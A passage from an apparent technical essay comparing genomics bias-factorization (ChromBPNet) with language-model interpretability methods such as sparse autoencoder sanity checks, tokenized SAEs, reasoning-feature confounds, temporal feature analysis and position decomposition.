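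The two-label example suggests that this happens because the remainder model has to detect "not" to counteract the bias model in letters. Mendelson and Belinkov don't regard the result as necessarily bad, since a classifier that handles overlapping sentences well may also need to represent the overlap. But finding the shortcut with a probe or in a feature of such a model doesn't show that the model still relies on it in the old way. The tests of ChromBPNet's remainder model examined its predictions and contribution scores, so they don't show whether its inner layers still represent Tn5's motif.

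All these methods also change the model during training. That suits Pampari and colleagues, who study the cell and can replace their network with a better one. People who interpret language models usually want to know what a particular finished model computes. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), for example, plants shortcuts of known effect in a dataset and then looks for the mechanism inside the classifier. Retraining that classifier with a frozen bias model would produce a different network, whose features might differ from the original's. To use bias factorization on a finished model, an investigator would have to keep its weights fixed and fit the bias model to its outputs or activations.

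## What counts as nuisance in a language model?

Pampari and colleagues use their network to study cells, so they lose nothing by discarding Tn5's preference. Someone interpreting a language model is studying the network itself. If the model uses a word's position to compute its answer, an explanation that leaves out position is wrong about the model.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who compute contribution scores have already argued over a simpler version of this problem. To divide a prediction into Shapley values, they add the model's inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one changes the expected output. They therefore need a rule for the inputs not yet added. Let S be the inputs added so far, x their actual values and f the model. The two usual rules are

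interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], with X_rest drawn without regard to x_S,

observational: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

The observational rule fills in values that usually accompany the known ones, and the interventional rule ignores such correlations.

Suppose a model outputs a word's rarity and ignores how legal the language is. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, are jointly normal with correlation 0.8, and equal 1 for the word in question. The interventional rule gives rarity a score of 1 and legality a score of 0. Under the observational rule, knowing only that legality is 1 raises the expected rarity from 0 to 0.8. Legality therefore gets 0.8 when it is considered first and 0 when it is considered second, for an average of 0.4, and rarity gets the other 0.6. An investigator using the observational rule would wrongly report that the model responds to legal language.

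*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in a model that predicts deaths from health survey data. Body mass index was not an input, but its observational score was still nonzero because it correlates with inputs such as waist size. Other researchers had treated this as a flaw in the observational rule, but Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on what the scores are for.

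Their example for being true to the model is a lender's algorithm. They ranked each applicant's inputs by score, replaced up to ten of them with average values, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one, which can include inputs that the model doesn't use, and changing those has no effect on the prediction. Their example for being true to the data is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to drugs. They simulated the response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational scores found more of the 40 genes than the interventional scores did.

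But Chen and colleagues found the genes more quickly by fitting a different linear model, one that spreads its weights over correlated genes. The interventional scores then worked about as well. In developing ChromBPNet, Pampari and colleagues similarly changed the model until scores that were true to the model were also informative about the cell. Someone explaining a finished language model can't change the model, so by this argument they need scores that are true to it.

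The drawback of those scores is that the interventional rule tests the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. Later work has mostly accepted that researchers must choose between the two kinds of score. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats both as useful. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two agree only when the inputs are independent, and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions.

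### Three sources of nuisance

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, similarly distinguishes two kinds of feature inside the network: "features of the activations", which describe patterns in the activation values, and "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. A pattern can appear in the activations without the model using it, and it can come from the interpretive tool or the data.

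The post illustrates tool artefacts with a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four features will nevertheless learn one feature for each combination, because one active feature per object is sparser than two. The "blue square" feature comes from the sparsity penalty, not from anything the model does with blue squares. The learned features can also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained autoencoders on the same model from different starting weights and could closely match fewer than 4% of their features. The Apollo post reports that the features also depend heavily on the text used to train the autoencoder.

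A second source of nuisance is a correlation in the dataset that defines a concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights, averages the activations over each sentence, and trains a simple probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe does better than chance, even though the network has learned nothing. Presumably it works because positive and negative reviews contain different words, which produce different activations even with random weights. A probe on the trained BERT could succeed for the same reason.

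Position is an example of a quantity that GPT-2 itself uses. According to the Apollo post, an autoencoder trained on the activations entering the first layer of GPT-2 small finds many features that each cover a short segment of the curve on which the model encodes position. A researcher studying meaning may want to remove these features, but without position the model could not distinguish "The nurse thanked the driver" from "The driver thanked the nurse". The division into segments, however, may come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

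Removal suits the dataset correlation best because, like Tn5's preference, the correlation comes from how someone collected the data, while the claim is about something else. A bias model could predict sentiment from the words alone, and a probe trained alongside the frozen bias model would then have to learn what the words alone don't predict. This requires no change to the language model. Using a better dataset is often simpler, and finding the correlation may not take sophisticated tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple baselines identified spurious correlations about as well as autoencoders did.

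Tool artefacts should also be removed, but repairing the tool seems better than subtracting its errors, because nobody has a separate measurement of those errors to train a bias model on. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes the repair approach. It calls an autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same features and activations, apart from their order and sign.

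An explanation should include any quantity the language model uses. Modelling that quantity separately can still help an investigator see what else the language model does, but the bias model is then a finding about the network and should be reported as one.

One quantity can be all of these at once. For example, an autoencoder may be biased toward frequent tokens, the words in the true sentences of a probe's dataset may be more common than those in the false ones, and the model may use frequency to predict the next word. So a quantity is a nuisance only relative to a particular claim. To test whether the model uses the quantity, the investigator has to change it while holding the rest fixed and see whether the output changes, as Ravuru and Srivastava did with shortcuts in text classifiers. A change in output is good evidence that the model uses the quantity, but the lack of one is weaker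 evidence that it doesn't, because networks often have redundant pathways, and one can make up for the loss of another.

### Can a random network stand in for closed chromatin?

For a language model, the counterpart of closed chromatin would be activations that contain the nuisance but none of the learned computation. The obvious candidate is activations from a network with random weights. This network has the same architecture and is run on the same text, with the same token frequencies, but has not been trained.

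Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this with the Pythia research models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on three randomized versions: the model before training, a version with all its weights replaced by random values with the same mean and variance, and a version that kept only the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input). As a control, they used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token occurred.

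They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder automatically. One language model wrote an explanation of each feature from the passages that activated it most. A model then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

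The features differed more than the scores did. In the random networks, most responded to a single token, such as "papers", "tasks" or "trainers". One responded to the letters "lat", whether they came from a newspaper's web address, the word "superlativeness" or the surname Dovlatov. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens, and found that the spread grew in later layers only in the trained networks. Features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor explanations in the random networks, and only the trained networks had such features with explanations that worked.

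A short calculation shows how a random network can preserve token identity. Suppose an activation is x = Dz + ε, where z is a long list with few non-zero entries (such as which token is present), D holds a direction for each entry, and ε is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The sparse list z stays the same and only the directions change, to WD, so an autoencoder can still find z. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random nonlinear layers can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which of these two effects matters more in real transformers.

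A random network is a reasonable counterpart to closed chromatin for token identity, but a poor one for any nuisance that the model learns in training. The random network may also represent token identity differently from the trained model, much as Tn5's preference differs between naked DNA and chromatin. The choice of random network also matters, since the versions with matched noise resembled the trained models more closely than the untrained originals did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests further comparisons, including partly trained models and models with only one block randomised. A test against 20 random copies can give a p-value no smaller than 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper calls passing these tests "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations of the same network may all pass.

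Some methods do separate trained from random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 concepts in raw activation dimensions, without an autoencoder, and found none in random versions of Qwen and Gemma and 11 in a random Mistral. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirmed that features from a random GPT-2 can have high explanation scores, but those features did not recur when the autoencoder was retrained from different starting weights. Recurrence is therefore a useful second test, though a strict one if so few features recur even in trained models.

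### Random features in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder stores a direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features. In the first baseline, they froze the decoder at random directions and trained only the encoder. In the second, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, they froze the encoder's weights.

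The table gives results for one type of autoencoder, with 73,728 features and about 160 active per token, on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

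Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. The probing test picks the feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and random guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, Korznikov and colleagues swap in feature values from "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

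The paper's headline results compare the best baseline for each measure with full training. The baseline scores 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline does that well on all three. The frozen decoder nearly matches full training on probing but scores only 0.55 on editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would fail completely at one half of the task and succeed completely at the other. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

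The soft-frozen decoder matches full training on editing, but it is less random than its name suggests. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A decoder direction that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a feature that was initially at right angles to it. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start will almost never have a similarity of 0.8 or more with a given feature, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment after training. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31, the editing score was still 0.68. With no movement, it fell to about 0.55. A small amount of learning therefore seems to account for much of the improvement over a fully frozen decoder.

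Across two language models, three layers and two types of autoencoder, full training did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so "match" overstates the overall result. But the gaps on interpretability and probing are small enough that a good score on either is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

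Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders recover known directions, using artificial activations built from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more frequent than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most frequent, so a bias towards common features can come from the autoencoder even if the model treats rare and common features alike. When all the directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none.

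The ratio of directions to dimensions probably matters a lot. In a toy test by Heap and colleagues with 512 directions in 256 dimensions, autoencoders recovered the directions almost perfectly at the right sparsity penalty. Autoencoders may also fail for reasons other than a high ratio. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) studied features that tend to occur together. None of 200 training runs recovered the full set, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect.

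### Replies from defenders

Defenders mostly accept these results and blame the scoring. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the 2025 finding, one participant quotes Leo Gao, first author of a well-known paper on scaling sparse autoencoders. Gao attributes the result to "problems with SAE evaluation methodology" and would bet that features from random networks are of much lower quality. Another participant notes that single-token features are the easiest to explain, because "activates on this token" is a complete and accurate explanation. This participant had found a feature for position in a trained model and would not expect one in a random network.

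The discussion also quotes Anthropic's 2023 test on a one-layer model with random weights. Its researchers found many single-token features there too, but could not make sense of most of the other features, and concluded that training creates structure beyond the distribution of tokens. Heap and colleagues' measurements of spread support this conclusion, and they say their result doesn't imply that autoencoders fail on trained models. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their paper a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

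Better scoring would help. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that the usual scores mix the quality of the written explanation with the interpretability of the feature, and proposes measures that don't use explanations. But better scoring answers only the claim that autoencoders find nothing. Researchers would still need a way to tell which features of a trained model reflect learned computation, and a high score doesn't show that. The Apollo post's objection would also still apply, because a feature can be easy to interpret and play no part in the model's computation. Its authors agree, in comments on the post, that their argument is not conclusive.

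### Measuring a nuisance without subtracting it

These baselines can show how much of a score is available without learning. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the frozen decoder as a baseline on vectors that summarise satellite images. With 16 active features on one dataset, the trained autoencoder left 8.4% of the variance unexplained. The baseline left about 47%, roughly as much as a standard linear method. So the trained autoencoder's gain over the linear method came from training the directions, not from having many to choose from.

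Subtraction also requires a correspondence between the two models. ChromBPNet can add its two models' logits because both sets refer to the same positions. But a random network's feature for "papers" has a direction with no known relation to any direction in the trained model, and a random dictionary has no entry that corresponds to a given learned feature.

Subtracting a random network's average score from the trained model's doesn't work either. Suppose half of a trained model's features respond to single tokens and score 0.95, while the other half are broader and score 0.85, for an average of 0.90. In a random network, 80% might be single-token features that score 0.95 and the rest meaningless ones that score 0.55, for an average of 0.87. The difference of 0.03 doesn't show that half of the trained model's features are broad, or which half.

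To subtract a nuisance, an investigator needs to predict the trained model's activations at each token position from the nuisance alone. For token identity, this prediction could come from a lookup table with one vector per vocabulary token.

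## Can token identity be separated from the features of a sparse autoencoder?

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, added such a lookup table to sparse autoencoders because many features in ordinary autoencoders seemed to do little more than mark a token. They estimated that 35–45% of the features in a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small mainly rebuild the activations of common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild those of common pairs. Among the first 21 features at layer 8, they found one for "told", one for "example" and one for "recipe" and its plural, and they judged more than half of the 21 uninteresting.

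Part of the reason lies in the language model. Dooms and Wilhelm ran each vocabulary token through the model with only the beginning-of-text marker before it, and compared the resulting activations with those from ordinary prompts of 128 tokens. In more than 20% of prompts, at every layer and in every model they tested, the closest match was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical one, such as a capitalised version. With a vocabulary of 50,000 or more, such a match would almost never happen by chance.

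The training text adds to the effect. Some short sequences are over a million times as common as others, so an autoencoder trained to minimise its average error can lower that error a lot by giving the common sequences their own features. Consistent with this, the autoencoder's errors were smaller on more frequent tokens.

### A vector for each token

An ordinary autoencoder rebuilds an activation a from its features f(a). A tokenized one also adds a vector L(t) that depends only on the current token t:

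f(a) = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc),

â = W_dec f(a) + b_dec + L(t).

W_enc and W_dec are the encoder and decoder weights, b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. L(t) doesn't count towards the limit on active features, so the autoencoder can use it to rebuild the part of the activation that usually comes with a token, and use its features for the rest.

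L(t) starts as the activation of the token run without context, multiplied by a constant α. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, multiplied by 1 − α, so that L(t) and the autoencoder together roughly reproduce the input. Setting α to 0.5 worked well throughout. Training adjusts the table and the features together. The table's learning rate is up to 100 times higher than the features', because each row changes only when its token appears.

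At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized autoencoders matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. The table helped at every layer from 5 to 11, and the tokenized versions reached the ordinary ones' final quality 6 to 10 times faster. Dooms and Wilhelm also tested a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, by replacing its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measuring how much its prediction loss rose.

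| Rise in Pythia-1.4B's loss | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 7.6% | 8.1% | 15.5% |
| Tokenized autoencoder | 4.5% | 5.5% | 12.1% |

The table removes about 41% of the extra loss at layer 12 but only 22% at layer 20, perhaps because later layers hold less information about the current token. These autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens, which Dooms and Wilhelm consider too few, though the ordinary autoencoders showed no sign of catching up.

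In the discussion under the online post *Tokenized SAEs*, a reader pointed out that a table of 50,257 extra vectors should help reconstruction whatever it contains. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that a tokenized autoencoder with about 6,000 features beat an ordinary one with about 49,000, and that the two have a similar number of vectors when the table is counted. However, the ordinary one had trained on only 130 million tokens and was still improving slightly faster than the tokenized one.

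### Are the remaining features better?

Dooms and Wilhelm compared the features themselves by scoring 20 from each of five autoencoders for complexity and consistency, without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from. Complexity runs from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), and consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

| Autoencoder | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
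| Public GPT-2 autoencoder | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard with table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The table raised complexity by 1.8 points for one type of autoencoder and 1.3 for the other. But the public autoencoder, which has no table, already scored 2.5, so the gain over the best autoencoder without a table is only half a point. With 20 features from each autoencoder, that gain could easily be chance, and Dooms and Wilhelm ask readers to treat the scores as preliminary.

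In an automatic count across whole dictionaries, fewer than 5% of the features in the tokenized autoencoders activated strongly on any single token. This shows that the table works as intended, but not that the other features represent topics or ideas. Among the first 25 or so features of one tokenized autoencoder, only one followed a theme across a text (the plots of films). Most of the others responded to short patterns, such as a number followed by a unit, or "that" after "shown", "found" or "revealed". At layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2, 10% to 50% of the tokenized autoencoders' features were dead, meaning that they hardly ever activated. In the worst cases, this was twice the rate in ordinary autoencoders.

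### Comparison with ChromBPNet

| | ChromBPNet | Tokenized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Enzyme's sequence preference | Identity of the current token |
| Bias part | Small network that reads DNA | One vector per vocabulary token |
| Source of the bias part | Cuts in closed chromatin | Each token run without context |
| During later training | Frozen | Changes along with the features |
| Input to the second part | Whole DNA sequence | Whole activation, token included |
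| Combination | Logits add, totals add | Vectors add |
| What researchers interpret | Remainder model | Features |

The most important difference from ChromBPNet is that the table keeps changing during training, so information can move between it and the features. ChromBPNet prevents this by freezing its bias model. The limit on active features favors storing information in the table, because the table doesn't count toward that limit. With squared error, the best L(t) is the average of what the features leave unexplained at token t, which can include information about the token's usual context.

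Suppose 90% of the occurrences of "defendant" are in legal documents, and legal documents add 1 unit along some direction in the activations. If no feature supplies this, the table's entry for "defendant" learns 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to explain in legal documents and −0.9 everywhere else. A feature for legal language would then hardly need to activate on "defendant" in a court report, and the word's absence from that feature's examples would puzzle anyone reading them. A ChromBPNet bias model that has learned a protein's footprint causes the same problem.

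The table does seem to move in this direction. After training, the token vectors still had a median cosine similarity of 0.91 to the context-free activations, but they were much better for identifying the last token of a prompt. Picking the most similar vector gave the right token 88–98% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 35–77% for the context-free activations. We would expect this if each vector had moved towards the average activation of its token in real text. But runs with different values of α ended with different amounts of the context-free activation in the table, so the division depends on the starting point as well as the data.

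In some of Dooms and Wilhelm's runs, a bug left the table frozen at its preset values. They call those autoencoders "quite suboptimal", but they were judging reconstruction, which can't show whether freezing the table gives a cleaner separation.

The autoencoder's encoder has access to the token, just as ChromBPNet's remainder model receives the whole sequence, including the bases that the enzyme prefers. The remainder model has many layers in which it can learn to ignore those bases, and Pampari and colleagues tested whether it did. The encoder has a single layer, in which each feature compares the activation with one direction. For a feature to ignore tokens completely, its direction would have to be at right angles to all 50,257 token vectors, and GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions almost certainly contain no such direction. A token can therefore still help activate a feature that no longer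 has to reconstruct it.

The reader who raised the size of the table also suggested subtracting L(t) before the encoder:

f(a) = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_dec − L(t)) + b_enc).

Dooms and Wilhelm had earlier tried something similar by removing the token directions from the encoder. Features for multi-word names then tended not to activate, which made them harder to interpret. In their example, a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature normally activates on each of the three words when the context fits. Here the token is part of the evidence for the concept, so removing it as nuisance also removes some of the signal the investigator wants.

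### Tokens that pass for reasoning

A token feature is easy to recognise when all its top examples contain the same word. It is harder to recognise when researchers select features by contrast, for instance those more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text, which many papers have called "reasoning features". Step-by-step solutions are full of words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature for one of those words would pass the same selection.

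Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from web text and found the tokens that most strongly activated each one. They then inserted three of these tokens, or a few short sequences, into web text that contained no reasoning. If a feature represents reasoning, its activation should barely change.

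They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. The table shows how many of the 100 features fell into each class for four models and layers, with maths solutions as the reasoning text.

| Model and layer | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | 54 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
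| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |

Across all the combinations, the inserted tokens triggered 45–90% of the features. That range is a little generous because it includes small effects and uses each feature's best result across several ways of inserting the tokens. A comparison with the original selection is more persuasive, as it shows that a few tokens moved these features about as much as real reasoning did. The average d from inserting the tokens was 0.52 to 1.47, compared with 0.68 to 1.04 between reasoning text and web text in the main models.

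Ma and colleagues ran a second test on 248 of the features that had not responded. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to hypothesize what each feature detected. Over up to ten rounds per feature, the model then generated non-reasoning text meant to activate the feature, and paraphrased the feature's top reasoning examples to try to stop them from activating it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classed 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to phrases that open a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal set-ups like "We are given".

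This second test is very strict, because a capable model with ten attempts could probably find a few counterexamples to almost any description of a feature. It would help to know how many uncontroversial features, such as one for French text, would pass the same test. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features, since a model could spread its reasoning over many of them.

They offer a small mathematical model of why sparsity favours the cue. Suppose an activation on reasoning text is

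h = a v₁ + b g,

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is the rest of the reasoning, which varies from text to text and spreads randomly over k − 1 other directions. An autoencoder with the usual penalty λ on active features shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any smaller ones to zero. Let a = b = 1 and k − 1 = 100, so that the two parts are equally strong overall, and let λ/2 = 0.3. The cue keeps 0.7 of its size. Each of the other 100 coordinates is typically about 0.1, so almost all of them vanish, and only about 0.04% of the varied part's energy is left. This happens even though the dictionary contains every direction it needs.

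A token table would account for the cue in this example, but the penalty would still remove the other coordinates because they are too small. A feature that responds to a cue can also matter to the model. Writing "wait" may well lead a language model to check its last step, and Ma and colleagues stress that cues and reasoning are often linked. When they strongly amplified three of the features in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Steering that strong might damage any computation, so the drops are weak evidence of what the features do.

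### What earlier tokens predict

A baseline for an activation can also come from the preceding tokens. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) approximated each activation by a weighted sum of the activations before it. With 500 tokens of context, this accounted for up to 80% of the variance. This is not strictly prediction, because they fitted the weights to the current activation, and 500 vectors can match a fair amount by chance. Still, an ordinary sparse autoencoder treats each token as if it were unrelated to the others, which is clearly wrong.

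Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides the activation x_t at position t into a predictable part and a new part:

x_t ≈ D p_t + D n_t, with n_t = σ(Dᵀ(x_t − D p_t)).

Both parts share the dictionary D. An attention layer computes p_t as a weighted average over earlier tokens, with weights determined by the current activation. The function σ keeps only a few large entries, so n_t is sparse, but p_t need not be. Here the subtraction does come before the encoder, as the reader suggested for the token table.

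Together, the two parts reconstruct activations of Gemma-2-2B about as well as ordinary autoencoders do. On web text, the predictable part makes up about 80% of the reconstruction by length, but alone it explains only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the new part. The predictable part therefore changes slowly, and most of the change from one token to the next is in the new part.

Lubana and colleagues then examined what each part represents. In the garden-path sentence "The old man the boat", readers first take "old man" as a phrase, then have to reinterpret "man" as the verb. When they grouped the words by the similarity of their features, Lubana and colleagues found that ordinary autoencoders gave the misleading reading and the predictable part gave the correct one. They also compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarity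 between subject and verb was almost the same in both versions in the predictable part, but differed greatly between versions in the new part and in ordinary features. The model processes "man" before it reads "the boat", so it can't yet determine the right reading. Lubana and colleagues suggest that it keeps both readings available.

Another test used 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clearly separated events. The predictable parts of tokens from the same event were much more alike than those of tokens from different events. Ordinary features showed little of this pattern and mostly grouped tokens by word, putting one "and" with another.

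Some of these results may come from the method itself. An average over earlier tokens changes slowly whatever it contains, and tokens in the same event are closer together, so their averages would tend to be similar anyway. An experiment that intervenes on the model is more convincing. Lubana and colleagues gave a model a long random walk over a small network of words, and it learned which words were neighbours. They then replaced part of the activation with the same part from a different word. When they replaced the predictable part, the model's next-word predictions changed as the network implied for four of nine words. Replacing any of the other sets of features did not have this effect for any word.

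### When the baseline explains the interesting part

Here, interpreting only the remainder, as in ChromBPNet, would discard the events of a story and keep features that mostly follow individual words, the features Dooms and Wilhelm wanted to remove. Tn5's preference can be removed because a small network can predict it, but it is a nuisance because it comes from the assay. For a language model, an investigator has to show separately that the part a baseline explains is irrelevant to the claim.

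Lubana and colleagues therefore keep and interpret both parts. Because the parts are trained together, they compete to explain the same activation, which is the problem that freezing is meant to prevent. In some runs, the new part suddenly took over the reconstruction and the predictable part contributed nothing. This happened often with Llama until the team changed the sparsity rule. They suggest training the predictable part to reconstruct the activation alone and the new part to reconstruct only the remainder, which would be close to ChromBPNet's two stages.

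The conference abstract of *Priors in time* calls its method a "Temporal SAE", but Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) use that name for a different method in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and train those to be similar at neighbouring tokens and different across texts. Probes on the resulting features identified the topic of an exam question much better than probes on ordinary features, and identified parts of speech almost as well. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that surface features still have an advantage, because the autoencoder has to reproduce the activation at every token.

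Both methods decide in advance which part should change slowly. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide for each feature. Feature j has a state h_j that carries over from one token to the next:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t),

where a_j(t) is its activation at the current token and λ_j is a learned number between 0 and 1. A feature with λ_j near 0 follows the current token, and one with λ_j = 0.99 averages over roughly the last 100. This adds one number per feature, about 16,000 in all, where Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion parameters, and Luo and colleagues report more accurate reconstruction as well.

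The slowest features carried much of the information about subject matter. Features chosen by λ_j alone identified the subject of a passage nearly as well as features chosen using the subject labels. In another test, Luo and colleagues trained probes to detect a malicious instruction hidden in text that an AI agent had read. Up to 350 tokens later, probes on fast features and on ordinary autoencoders had fallen towards chance, while probes on slow features stayed further above it.

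The slow features nevertheless scored lower than the fast ones on automated interpretability, with 0.84 against 0.93 in Pythia-160M and 0.79 against 0.89 in Gemma-2-2B. Selecting features by that score would favour the fast ones, which respond to letters and word fragments.

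## Can position and very large activations be set aside?

A lookup table can also hold one vector per position, and averaging is enough to fill it. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, ran GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2 on thousands of text sequences. They split the activation at position t of sequence c into four parts:

h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + r(c,t),

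μ = mean of h(c,t) over all sequences and positions,

pos(t) = mean of h(c,t) over sequences, minus μ,

ctx(c) = mean of h(c,t) over positions, minus μ.

The remainder r(c,t) is what these three parts leave over. Statisticians use the same split in a two-way analysis of variance, with position and context as the factors.

In GPT-2, the position averages follow a smooth curve that spans about 11 of the 768 dimensions. The position averages are almost at right angles to the context averages, which cluster by document. Song and Zhong divided the size of the position part by the size of the whole activation (minus μ), measuring each along its own strongest direction. On the same web text, the ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2, 0.78 for BERT, 0.30 for BLOOM and 0.14 for Llama 2.

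### What averaging cannot separate

Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 6 throughout a contract and 2 throughout a recipe, except at the contract's third word, where an extra 6 makes it 12. Position has no effect. The overall mean μ is 5, and the averages give the following.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Context part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, value | 6 | 6 | 12 | +3 |
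| Recipe, value | 2 | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Position part | −1 | −1 | +2 | |
| Contract, remainder | −1 | −1 | +2 | |
| Recipe, remainder | +1 | +1 | −2 | |

Position 3 gets a value of +2, although only one word in one text was unusual. The recipe also leaves a remainder of −2 at a place where nothing unusual happened.

With thousands of sequences, a single word would hardly change the averages, but a pattern shared by many texts would. If every text opens with a heading, or every prompt in a dataset has its answer in the same place, then pos(t) includes the heading or the answer. An effect that depends on both position and wording, such as a word that matters only at the start of a text, ends up partly in the remainder. Song and Zhong say the remainder is not negligible and contains information about individual tokens, but they do not study it closely.

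Random text might isolate the effect of position, as closed chromatin isolates Tn5 bias, because it has positions but no headings or answers. Song and Zhong ran BLOOM on randomly drawn tokens and found that the position averages had a smooth, low-dimensional shape similar to that from ordinary text. Subtracting these averages from ordinary text would also require the vectors themselves to match.

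In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of average to test whether models need position information. In versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, they removed the position vectors (including μ) of the first four tokens inside the attention layers. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6.1 to 12.3 in a version with explicit position encoding and from 7.6 to over 1,000 in a version without it. Removing everything except position from the same four tokens raised perplexity only to 6.6 and 8.2 in the same two versions.

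The first few tokens matter so much partly because an attention head's weights over the current and earlier tokens must add up to one, even when none of those tokens is relevant. Many heads put most of the weight on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. When Dong and colleagues removed position from the attention calculation, the weights on the first tokens fell sharply. Song and Zhong left the first token out of their analysis because it draws so much attention that it distorts the plots.

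### One direction with most of the variance

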